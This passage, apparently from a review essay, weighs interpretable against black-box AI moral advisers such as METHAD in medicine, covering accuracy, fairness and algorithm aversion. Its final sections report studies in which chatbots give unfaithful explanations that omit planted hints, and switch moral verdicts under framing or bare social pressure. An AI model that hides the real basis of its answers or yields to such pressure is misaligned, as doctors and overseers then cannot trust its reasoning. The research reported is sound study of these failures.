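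This is a warning that a model can be readable in principle and still confuse its users. But all participants received a summary of which features mattered most to the model, which made the black boxes easier to understand. Participants also never saw the black box that scored seven points higher on houses. They saw a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it scored 78% among the top quarter of houses, the same as the single decision tree. The study therefore doesn't show that people could understand the higher-scoring black box. Predicting an output is also easier than judging whether it is right. For example, a doctor might correctly guess that an adviser will say "accept" without being able to tell whether it should.

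In other tests too, the accuracy gap between readable models and less readable ones varies. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes how Johansson and colleagues compared models on 16 classification tasks in drug research. Combinations of many models were more accurate than readable ones, but only by a limited amount. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. In its developers' own tests, the network matched leading black-box models on some datasets and did worse than the best of them on others.

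*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The methods that optimized most for small models took much longer to train. When the task was to predict a number, some methods did consistently better than others, so a poor result for one readable model is weak evidence against readable models in general. Rudin similarly criticizes comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a recent neural network.

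### From an accurate output to a good decision

All these tests measure the model alone, but a moral adviser affects a patient only through what the doctor does with its advice. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a more accurate black box can therefore lead to worse results, because doctors may refuse to use a system they don't understand, or overrule it when it is right. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Hatherley and colleagues report that it is most common when users are experts, when they have seen the system make a mistake, and when they find it opaque.

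Suppose a doctor judges 80% of hard cases correctly on her own. A black-box system is right in 95% of them, but she follows it in only 30% of the cases where they disagree. If each case has two options and her mistakes are independent of the system's, she is right in about 85% of cases. Now suppose she instead uses an explainable system that is right 90% of the time, and its reasons help her tell its good advice from its bad. When they disagree, she follows it 70% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. She is then right in 91% of cases, even though this system is less accurate than the black box.

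The result depends on the reasons helping her judge when the adviser is right. If she followed the readable adviser in 30% of disagreements regardless of whether it was right, she would be right in only 83% of cases, and the black box would be the better choice. Hatherley and colleagues show that London can't infer better outcomes from better predictions alone, but experiments are needed to find out whether readable systems do better in practice.

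*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews experiments in which people made judgments with the help of AI systems. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews using a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right about 54% of the time, no better than the 56% achieved by people without the system. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

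These studies show that an accuracy score can't predict how well people will decide, but they don't show that explanations would help. In several other studies that Buijsman cites, showing people which features had influenced an output brought little or no improvement. He replies that participants in such studies usually didn't understand the system any better afterward, so the studies don't test the value of understanding. He may be right, but his reply makes the benefit of explanations hard to disprove, since any failure could be blamed on a poor explanation.

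He has some positive evidence. Explanations designed to make an answer easy to check have reduced over-reliance in a few studies. In another study, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either only answers or answers with explanations. Those who received only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it when it began to make more mistakes.

Buijsman also gives reasons for wanting explanations even from a very accurate system. People who want to contest a decision may accept the facts but object to the reasoning, which they can do only if they know what it was. Developers need to know why a system failed in order to prevent similar failures. Many philosophers think people have a right to argue for their own interests and to shape their own lives, even if a process that ignored them would produce equally good results. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system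 leads to better outcomes despite these difficulties, nobody can object to it on the basis of outcomes alone.

Buijsman would require an explanation of the decision rather than of the system. A person may use opaque AI if they decide for reasons they can state, but he warns against systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision itself. A moral adviser that tells the doctor to accept the refusal is close to this kind, while one that lists the questions to ask first would leave her to reach a decision she can explain.

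Fazelpour goes further and argues that using a less accurate model can make the final decisions more accurate. One reason is that people and models can make up for each other's weaknesses. If a doctor is good at judging a patient's capacity but tends to miss pressure from relatives, a model that is slightly worse overall but good at spotting such pressure could help her more than a better model that misses the same cases she does. Another reason is that an update that is more accurate on average may start making mistakes on cases where users had learned to trust the old version, so a less accurate update that keeps the familiar behaviour may lead to better decisions.

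He also warns that simplicity doesn't always have the effects people want. In one study he cites, people lost trust in a prediction when they saw that it came from a simple decision tree. If the purpose of readability was to gain their trust, any accuracy given up for it was wasted.

An accuracy score also doesn't measure what doctors learn from a system. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine a doctor who plans one treatment while a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into why ethnicity matters and finds a link to a genetic risk she had overlooked. If she had deferred to a black box, she might have chosen the same treatment, but she would have been no better prepared for the next patient. Lim and colleagues treat this learning as one benefit to weigh against accuracy, and say that a black box may still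 be the better choice overall.

### Whether a demand for explanations defeats the purpose

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) objects to a general requirement that AI be "explicable", or explainable. He argues that people can use an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. For example, a bank that learns why a system rejected a loan must be able to judge whether the reason was proper. But if the bank already has a list of proper reasons, it could write them into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning. The requirement would then make machine learning redundant in the cases where people most want explanations.

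Knowing which considerations are proper does not always remove the need for machine learning. METHAD's designers knew the proper considerations but still needed a learning algorithm to weigh them. People can also recognise a bad reason without having a full list of good ones. Hardly anyone drawing up rules for kidney transplants would think to write "ignore the colour of the patient's car", but people would object if they found that the colour counted.

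Robbins also argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on what produced it. Refusing a loan calls for an explanation, while many everyday uses of AI don't. Buijsman's proposal is similar, but Robbins goes further and concludes that machine learning shouldn't make any decision that needs explaining. By that standard, a hospital couldn't let a black box decide whether to override a refusal of treatment, though it is less clear whether the rule covers a black box that only advises.

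In a later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) separates outputs that people can verify from those they can't. A biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous, and a win can show that a surprising move in a board game was good. Nothing comparable can show that someone was the best candidate for a job, because people disagree about which qualities should count. Most moral advice can't be verified either, for a similar reason.

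Robbins concludes that post hoc explanations have no ethical value even here, where explanations seem essential. He compares them to translations from a language that nobody can read, because people cannot check whether they match what the model did. The paper sets aside models that are readable from the start, so it gives no reason to reject a readable moral adviser. If anything, it strengthens the case for one, because people need to judge the considerations behind the advice, and a readable model shows the ones it actually used.

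### What this means for moral advisers

Clinical ethics has few labelled cases, which is why METHAD's designers ruled out a deep network. It also has widely used principles, such as autonomy and avoiding harm, which give a model the kind of meaningful features Rudin describes. Under these conditions, there is little reason to expect a black box trained from scratch on the same few cases to beat a good readable model.

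A shortage of labelled cases does much less harm to a general chatbot, because it has already learned from an enormous amount of text. It can also read an ordinary description, including details that METHAD's form has no place for. Suppose such details determine the right answer in 8 of every 100 cases. A chatbot that reads the doctor's notes could take them into account, but a model that sees only the form could not, however flexible it is.

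That advantage would come from better information, though people could easily mistake it for a benefit of using a black box. A longer form, or a readable model with a free-text step that a person checks, might recover part of the advantage. Open-ended descriptions will still contain details that no form covers, and the chatbot probably handles those better.

### A comparison that could settle it

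To find out, researchers would need a set of new cases that no system has been trained on, each with a full description and a completed form. Several ethicists would judge each case independently, to show where experts disagree. The researchers would then test four systems on these cases: a readable model given the form, a complex model trained on the same forms, a chatbot given only the form, and a chatbot given the full description. The difference in accuracy between the two chatbots would show how much the extra information helps. Since the two models trained on forms use the same information, researchers could compare them to measure how much accuracy, if any, is lost by making a model readable.

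The set would have to be larger than METHAD's 69 cases. Suppose that in 20% of cases, exactly one of two advisers is right. Researchers would then need about 155 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in accuracy, and about 625 for a five-point difference.

Existing work only partly addresses this question. Bell and colleagues ran readable and complex models on the same cases and then tested how well people understood the models, but the cases were about grades and house prices, not moral questions. Meier's 2026 paper compares METHAD with chatbots, but the results it discusses for METHAD and for the chatbots come from different cases, so they can't show which gives better answers.

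Even a clear result would cover only the advisers' own answers. Researchers would also need to give each adviser to a separate group of doctors and compare their decisions, including in cases where the advice was wrong. If doctors caught more of the readable adviser's mistakes than of the chatbot's, they could make better decisions with the readable adviser even if the chatbot scored higher.

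## How explainability can conflict with fairness, and how it can serve it

Two advisers can be equally accurate and still distribute their mistakes differently. If each makes ten mistakes per 100 patients, one might make all ten about patients from the same minority, while the other's mistakes are spread randomly across all patients.

Fairness can also refer to outcomes, meaning who gets what, or to procedure, meaning how people reach the decision. A hospital could divide dialysis places evenly between rich and poor patients by a secret method, or it could explain every step of a method that gives most places to the rich. Explainability can make outcomes less fair while making the procedure fairer. Simplifying a rule so that everyone can read it may reduce some group's share of the places, but it also lets patients see how the hospital treated them and object.

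### A short rule that misses half the suitable patients

Suppose a hospital has 50 places on a treatment programme and 200 patients, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Half of each group would benefit, and by the same amount. In group A, a blood test identifies everyone who would benefit. In group B, the blood test is always negative, but a scan identifies the patients who would benefit. A doctor who looks at both results finds 100 suitable patients and can draw lots among them, giving each group about 25 places.

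Now the hospital drops the scan to keep the rule simple. The 50 patients with a positive blood test get all the places, and they all come from group A, so nobody from group B gets one. All 50 benefit, so the rule looks perfect to anyone who checks only how the chosen patients do.

Dropping the scan also makes a patient's group informative. When doctors had both test results, knowing the group told them nothing more. Without the scan, a negative blood test means that a patient from group A won't benefit, while a patient from group B still has an even chance. If the programme later expands, the hospital will choose patients better by asking which group each belongs to. Asking would help group B here, but it can hurt a group that is disadvantaged from the start.

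### Why simple rules can always be improved

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved a general result about people competing for a limited number of places. Apart from a technical condition that rules out coincidental ties, they make these assumptions:

- Only a person's features, such as test results or grades, determine how qualified they are. Two people with the same features are equally qualified, whatever their group.
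- One group is disadvantaged at every level. If features x make someone better qualified than features y, then A(x) / D(x) > A(y) / D(y), where A and D are the numbers of people with those features in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups.
- A simple rule sorts people into boxes by checking some features and ignoring the rest. Everyone in a box gets the box's average score, and the highest-scoring boxes go first. Short decision trees work this way.

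They judge a rule by its efficiency (the average qualification of the people admitted) and its equity (the share of places that go to the disadvantaged group). They prove that every simple rule has an alternative that does at least as well on both measures however many places there are, and strictly better on both for some number of places.

An example with invented numbers, modelled on one of theirs, shows how this works. Each group has 500 people, and only those with both feature 1 and feature 2 are qualified. In the advantaged group, 90% have feature 1 and, independently, 80% have feature 2. In the disadvantaged group the figures are 10% and 20%. That makes 360 qualified people in one group and 10 in the other. With 100 places, and lots drawn wherever people tie, different rules give these average results:

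| Rule | Qualified people admitted | Disadvantaged people admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 74 | 10 |
| Feature 1, but the ten qualified disadvantaged people go first | 76 | 17 |
| Feature 1, with the advantaged group first | 80 | 0 |
| Both features | 100 | 3 |

The rule in the top row puts all 500 people with feature 1 in one box, including the ten qualified people from the disadvantaged group, who have no way to show that they also have feature 2. Moving these ten to the front raises both numbers, as the second row shows. The same move works on any box that mixes qualified and less qualified people from both groups, because some disadvantaged people in the box always have its best features. The proof is harder when each box contains only one group. In that case, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that the rule must rank someone from the advantaged group above someone from the disadvantaged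 group with identical features, and they use this to construct the improvement.

The third row illustrates their other main result. Among people with feature 1, 80% of the advantaged group are qualified but only 20% of the disadvantaged group. A selector who can't see feature 2 and cares only about efficiency therefore has a reason to put the advantaged group first, which leaves the other group with nothing. A selector who sees both features has no such reason. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this incentive appears whenever a rule ignores group membership and lumps together people who aren't equally qualified.

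The effect can be strong even when group membership plays no part in whether someone is qualified. In another of their examples, a person is qualified if they have at least two of three features. Suppose 90% of the advantaged group have each feature, against 10% of the disadvantaged group, and a selector may check only one fact about each person. If half the applicants get in, 91% of those chosen by any one feature are qualified, compared with 97% of those chosen by group membership.

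Some evidence suggests that real employers respond this way. Many US localities have "ban-the-box" policies, which stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a large field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly after such policies took effect. One explanation is that employers who could no longer ask about criminal records used race to guess which applicants had one.

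### What the theorem means for readable advisers

The better rule in the table has to use group membership, which the law may forbid. The rule that uses both features and ignores group admits only three disadvantaged people, fewer than the simple rule does. It scores lower on equity partly because "equity" here counts the places that go to disadvantaged people, whether or not they are qualified. Someone who thinks fairness means an equal chance for equally qualified people would still prefer this rule, since it gives every qualified person a 27% chance of a place instead of 20%.

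The assumption about disadvantage also requires more than a lower average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which one group is slightly less qualified on average but has more of its members at the very top. Ignoring a feature in that case gives selectors a reason to favour that group.

More importantly for hospitals, the theorem shows that a better complex rule exists, but not that anyone can find it. A few dozen training cases may be too few, and the black box a company sells may not be the better rule.

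A readable model also isn't always simple in this sense. METHAD weighs all twenty answers on its form, and a black box using the same form would have no more information about the patient. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against leaving out information than against letting people read the model.

### Explanations that are less reliable for some groups

A hospital that keeps a complex model and adds post hoc explanations can create a different kind of unfairness. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) imagine a diagnostic system that wrongly relies on details such as the patient's postcode. The explanations reveal this when the patient is a man, so doctors ignore the system and use their own judgement. When the patient is a woman, the explanations wrongly point to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the system. Women therefore get more wrong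 diagnoses, even though the system is equally bad for both groups.

To test whether explanations differ in this way, Dai and colleagues applied six post hoc methods to simple linear models and neural networks, using three standard datasets about credit, school performance and reoffending. They compared men with women in the first two datasets and racial groups in the third. To test whether an explanation was faithful, they slightly changed the features it marked as unimportant and recorded how far the model's prediction moved. A large change means the explanation left out something that affects the prediction. They also measured whether similar people got similar explanations, whether repeating the method gave the same explanation, and how many features each explanation listed.

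Explanation quality differed significantly between groups in 30 of 162 comparisons, or 18.5%. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold. Eleven of the 30 differences were in the number of features listed, which isn't necessarily unfair, since a model may really use more features for one group. Without that measure, 19 of 126 comparisons still show a difference. On the test of faithfulness, seven of the eleven significant differences involved the neural network. SHAP, a popular explanation method, gave significant differences in 30% of its comparisons, compared with 11% for LIME and 4% for MAPLE.

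The study shows that an average score for explanation quality can hide a gap between groups. A model that people can read directly avoids this particular problem because the explanation is the model itself. No doctors or other users took part in the study, so it can't show that anyone would make worse decisions for one group.

### Giving up accuracy for a fair procedure

Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, argue for explainability on grounds of fairness. They accept much of Alex London's case for accuracy when the aim is to get the most benefit from scarce resources. But they think patients competing for those resources are also owed a fair procedure, and that a black box undermines it. Nobody can check whether improper considerations affected the result, and it is hard to trace who was responsible when something goes wrong.

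Their main example is the allocation of livers. For about two decades, most countries have given priority to the patients most likely to die soon without a transplant. Doctors estimate that risk with a score called MELD, which uses three blood measurements. The United Kingdom has moved to a system with 28 variables, 7 about the donor and 21 about the recipient, to direct each liver to the patient in whom it should last longest. This system is harder to follow, but each variable still has a weight that people can inspect. Researchers have also built neural networks that match livers to patients more accurately, but nobody can report how much each variable counted in those matches.

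Designers can leave ethnicity, occupation and address out of such a network. Rueda and colleagues point out that a combination of clinical variables may still carry the same information, and a patient who moves down the waiting list could never find out whether it did.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), although they are generally sceptical of demands for explainability. They would choose the more accurate black box for detecting irregular heartbeats, and they oppose requiring post hoc explanations, which they think give only "ersatz understanding". But if a system decides which patients with kidney damage are eligible for a limited number of dialysis machines, they recommend a model that is interpretable from the start. They call any loss of accuracy "the price we pay for procedural fairness".

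### What the patients who lose out could say

The patients harmed by a less accurate rule are not always the ones who benefit from the fair procedure. Suppose that, with 100 livers to allocate, 80 patients would survive for five years if a black box chose the recipients, and 76 if a readable rule did. The families of the four additional patients who die could reasonably ask why an explanation mattered more than their relatives' lives. Rueda and colleagues acknowledge that patients could complain about a less accurate rule, but they reply only that opacity makes it hard to trace responsibility, which is a weak answer to patients who would have survived under the black box.

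A better answer considers what patients would choose before they know who will get a liver. If the black box improves everyone's chances, they have good reason to choose it. But some may doubt that it improves theirs. Suppose a woman belongs to a group that hospitals have often treated badly. Under the readable rule, her chance of getting a liver and surviving is 40%. Under the black box it is 42% if the system is fair to her group and 32% if it has a hidden bias against them. She has reason to prefer the readable rule if she thinks a hidden bias is more than 20% likely.

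A hospital could reduce her doubt without explaining how the system reaches its decisions, by publishing how many livers each group receives and how long the recipients live. Rueda and colleagues think that checking performance across groups is not enough, because bias also reflects wider inequalities in health. Such checks also cover only the groups that somebody thought to compare. Still, they would address part of her worry. A readable rule would need the same checks, because people can read a rule without noticing whom it leaves out.

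Public opinion gives the procedural argument limited support. Rueda and colleagues cite research by Nussberger and colleagues, who found that people value both accuracy and interpretability but tend to choose accuracy when the two conflict in the allocation of scarce treatments. Most members of two citizens' juries also chose accuracy for kidney transplants. This evidence concerns the general public, not patients who had just lost a place.

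Procedural fairness can therefore justify a small loss of accuracy, especially where hidden bias is plausible and hard to detect from results. It is a much less convincing reason to accept a large loss, and neither paper says how large a loss would be too much. Rueda and colleagues would sometimes accept a black box, for example when there are enough livers for every compatible patient. When a hospital uses a black box to turn patients away, they want the hospital to explain why it adopted the system, which ethical criteria guide the allocation, and how the final decision was made.

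### The principle that METHAD left out

METHAD can't advise on who should get a liver, because its designers, Meier and colleagues, left out justice, the fourth principle in the textbook they followed. They found no agreed theory of justice to build in. Libertarians emphasise free choice, communitarians the welfare of the community, egalitarians equal access, and utilitarians the greatest total well-being. Health systems differ too. Britain's puts great weight on how many years of good-quality life a treatment provides for its cost, while the US has traditionally left people to arrange much of their own care. During the Covid-19 pandemic, countries published noticeably different guidelines for allocating intensive-care beds. The team didn't want to settle these disputes in a pilot program, so it left them to the user.

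In *Automating Justice*, a published reply, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) reject the idea that developers can avoid the question of justice. They consider it unethical to design an adviser like METHAD without taking into account that it would operate in a health system where some people already struggle to get critical care.

They are right that leaving justice out of METHAD doesn't keep questions of justice out of the decisions made with it. Suppose two patients need the last intensive-care bed, and METHAD returns 0.86 for one and 0.81 for the other. It has approved treatment for each patient without comparing them, but a tired doctor may well give the bed to the one with the higher score. The scores depend heavily on expected gains in length and quality of life, so she would be using something close to the utilitarian answer that the team had declined to build in.

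Rahimzadeh and colleagues don't say which theory of justice METHAD should have used, so they leave the designers' original problem unsolved. Their own experience is with software that helps committees decide which researchers may use people's genetic data. Every applicant fills in the same form, the software compares the request with the terms donors agreed to, and researchers can predict a refusal and appeal against it. The software makes this procedure fairer because the donors' consent already settles which uses are allowed, but there is no comparable document for deciding who should get the last bed.

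METHAD could at least prevent its scores from being used as a ranking, which wouldn't require a theory of justice. It could check whether another patient needs the same resource and, if so, show a warning instead of the score.

### Unfair advice that looks clear

Information missing from the form can make advice unfair even when only one patient is involved. Suppose a woman who speaks little English refuses a blood transfusion, and no interpreter is available. She can't explain the risks back to the doctor, so the doctor gives her a low grade for capacity. In the small invented network that gave 0.38 for a competent refusal, lowering the value for autonomy from 0.79 to 0.50 raises the output to 0.60. The advice then changes from respecting her refusal to treating her against her will.

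Anyone can trace that result. The chart shows a low value for autonomy, which comes from the grade for capacity. Each step follows from the one before, but nothing on the screen indicates that an interpreter would have changed the answer. After following the calculation, a doctor may be more confident in the advice, even though the calculation began with a mistake that rarely affects patients who speak her language.

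The answers about quality of life can cause a similar problem. Meier and colleagues note that people without a disability often underestimate how good life is for those who have one. METHAD lets staff enter these values without asking the patient. If they guess and rate her quality of life too low, the program will underestimate what she stands to gain from treatment, and the chart will present their guess as a fact about her. Meier and colleagues recommend involving patients in such questions, which would help when the patient can answer.

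### One moral tradition for everyone

The textbook's principles are one approach to medical ethics among several. Some ethicists believe that doctors of any culture or religion can accept them. Others think that morality involves more than applying principles, and prefer to start from comparable past cases, the patient's life story or feminist ethics. Meier and colleagues regard their choice of principles as a limitation and say that people should use METHAD only where they consider guidance from these principles appropriate.

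A doctor can make that judgement, but the patient may never get the chance. Suppose a competent woman wants her brother to decide for her, because that is how her family makes important decisions. METHAD's form treats a brother as someone to consult when the patient can't decide for herself. The program therefore can't record that she has chosen to leave the decision to him, and it may give most weight to her own preference even though she considers it less important than his.

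An overall accuracy figure can hide this kind of failure. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients share the adviser's moral outlook, and its advice suits 95% of them but only half of the other ten. The advice suits 90.5% of patients overall, but a patient in the minority is ten times as likely to get unsuitable advice. Applying the same readable rule to everyone makes the procedure consistent, but it doesn't make these outcomes fair.

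Rahimzadeh and colleagues want the training data for such systems to include the values of the patients, families and communities affected by the decisions. This would be better than relying only on ethicists, but if the designers pooled everyone's values, the minority would still be outvoted 90 to 10. Meier and colleagues suggest adapting METHAD's nodes and connections to regional, cultural and legal differences. That might work for two hospitals in different countries, but it won't help two patients in neighbouring beds who come from different traditions unless someone asks each of them how she wants to make the decision.

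## Whether a chatbot's stated reasons are the real ones

A general chatbot can take in a doctor's full notes and give reasons for its advice, but those reasons may not be what produced the advice. Doctors may therefore still have to choose between a capable adviser and one that explains itself. If a doctor asks why she should accept her patient's refusal of blood, the chatbot might answer that the patient is a competent adult who understands the risk, when its advice came from something else, such as a phrase in her question that showed which way she was leaning. The stated reason would then be unfaithful, even though it is a good reason to accept the refusal.

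Many current models write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer usually contains an explanation too, and this is often all the user sees. The model generates both texts, and either can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't simply compare an explanation with the real cause of an answer, because they usually don't know the real cause. The most common test gets round this by planting one:

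1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. If the answer changes to B, treat the hint as the cause.
4. Check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = explanations that mention the hint / answers that the hint changed

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the explanations for 10 of those 40 mention it, the rate is 25%. The other 60 answers are left out because the hint didn't change them.

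*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early version of this test by Turpin and colleagues (2023). They added cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, or a pattern in where the correct answers appeared in the worked examples. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention the cues.

Later models are trained to reason at length before answering, which might have made their explanations more complete. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete.

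Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with public weights, using 498 academic questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers.

Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a doctor who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. The exact rates are uncertain because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as mentioning a hint. In earlier work, Young classified the same responses in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

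Real prompts contain influences that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for these by changing parts of a prompt and asking again. In one example, a model chose from a list that included the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb*. It picked the cartoon in 30 out of 30 responses when it was listed first but in only four when it was listed last, so the cartoon's position mattered more than its fame. The order in which a doctor lists her options could affect the advice she gets in the same way, and she would have no reason to suspect it.

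### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests work only on models that are influenced by hints, and newer models are influenced less often. Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable test dedicated to faithful reasoning. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose testing instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, as it should if it names the factors that decided the answer.

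In their experiment, a model answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers then change one or two facts, and a second model predicts how the first will answer the new version. It makes one prediction without seeing the explanation and another after reading it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

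If the observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A score of 100% would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score would mean that they made the observer less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven sets of questions. Every model's explanations helped overall, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. The average score was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas about driverless cars, the lowest of the seven sets.

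In one of these dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and said that because the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, so the stated principle can't have been the reason for its choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

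A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, but this random variation explains only part of such reversals, at least in two of the models Mayne and colleagues studied. They estimated that an observer who knew each model's most likely answer to every question would have scored 78% for one model and 91% for the other, while the models' explanations produced scores of about 35%.

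The positive result also calls for some caution, because scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points when the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This small drop suggests that models have some knowledge of their own workings that outsiders lack, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could have supplied. When a chatbot explains its advice, much of the explanation may be a good guess about why anyone would give that advice.

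### Moral answers that change with the question

In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, but how a user presents a moral question can still change the answer.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used four models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, which is about what random variation would produce. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3%.

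The explanations did not reflect this. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted confident words such as "clearly" and hedges such as "perhaps". After a change in point of view, the balance moved towards confidence by less than one word per 1,000. A reader would not notice so small a shift, but the explanations should have sounded less sure, because the verdicts had become less dependable.

In one case, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. Three of the four models thought nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models now blamed him. In its explanation, Claude called him "paternalistic", although he had treated his girlfriend the same way in both versions. A human reader might also find him more defensive in the second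 version, but an explanation based on that would have mentioned his attitude to the criticism, not just his behaviour over the tea.

Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it also changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original stories. Some of that was random variation, but it suggests that writing out reasons can affect the verdict. When the prompt contained only the story, with no instructions, the share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and the models mostly offered support and practical advice instead. Someone who just tells a chatbot about a quarrel may therefore get a kinder assessment than someone who asks the same model for a ruling.

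Models can also change their answers when told what other people think. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine older models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any argument for it. On moral questions, strong pressure led the models to abandon 37.1% of the answers that matched the benchmark's labels and 36.8% of those that didn't. On factual questions, the models were more likely to accept a correction than to give up a correct answer.

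Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish helpful pressure from misleading pressure on moral questions. Their evidence is weak, because the models matched the moral labels only half the time before any pressure, no better than guessing between two options. If the labels are that loosely related to the models' answers, we should expect pressure towards a label and pressure away from it to change answers at similar rates. The experiment does show that a bare claim about other people's opinions can change a model's answer to a moral question. Under such pressure, GPT-4o changed 13% of the answers that had matched the labels, and the smaller GPT-4o mini changed 68%.

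*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides better evidence about recent models. Huang gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, varying the form of the question but not the story. A model that approves of an action should answer "yes" when asked whether it approves and "no" when asked whether it opposes it. On a scale where −1 means always answering "no" to both questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on moved the score 0.70 towards zero.

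Some newer models had a different bias, which this comparison missed. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on yes/no questions, but when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it favoured the option that affirmed the statement in the question. More reasoning reduced this bias but did not remove it. The form of the question biased every model in at least one setting, although Claude Opus 5 showed very little bias when it reasoned at maximum length. The effects were strongest on dilemmas where a model rated the two options similarly, and users are also most likely to want help with these dilemmas.

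The models did much better when they could state a decision in their own words. They chose one option in 97.5% of these responses, and their decisions correlated closely with their numerical ratings of the same options (typically 0.87). A doctor who asks "What should I do, and why?" is therefore likely to get a more consistent answer than one who asks for a yes or no. Huang didn't change the stories, so the experiment can't show whether current models still react to point of view as the older ones did.

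People's moral judgements also shift with wording and order, so inconsistency alone doesn't make a chatbot worse than a colleague. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether these effects are larger in models, although Huang cites a 2025 study that found the yes/no problem far greater in models than in people. The difficulty for the doctor is that the chatbot gives a fluent explanation with whichever answer she happens to get. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found a related mismatch, in which some models justified their choices with high moral principles that the choices didn't reflect.

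### Reading the network directly

If stated reasons are unreliable, researchers could try to find the real ones inside the network. Much of a language model consists of small units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number that sets how strongly it adds a fixed pattern to the model's working state. Researchers long considered neurons hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things.

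Recent work at Anthropic is more encouraging. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of question, about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a model's answer about a fact usually requires altering many neurons, but most of these represent concepts related to the fact.

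Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire wrote short descriptions of neurons in another model (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). Given only a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and to help find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

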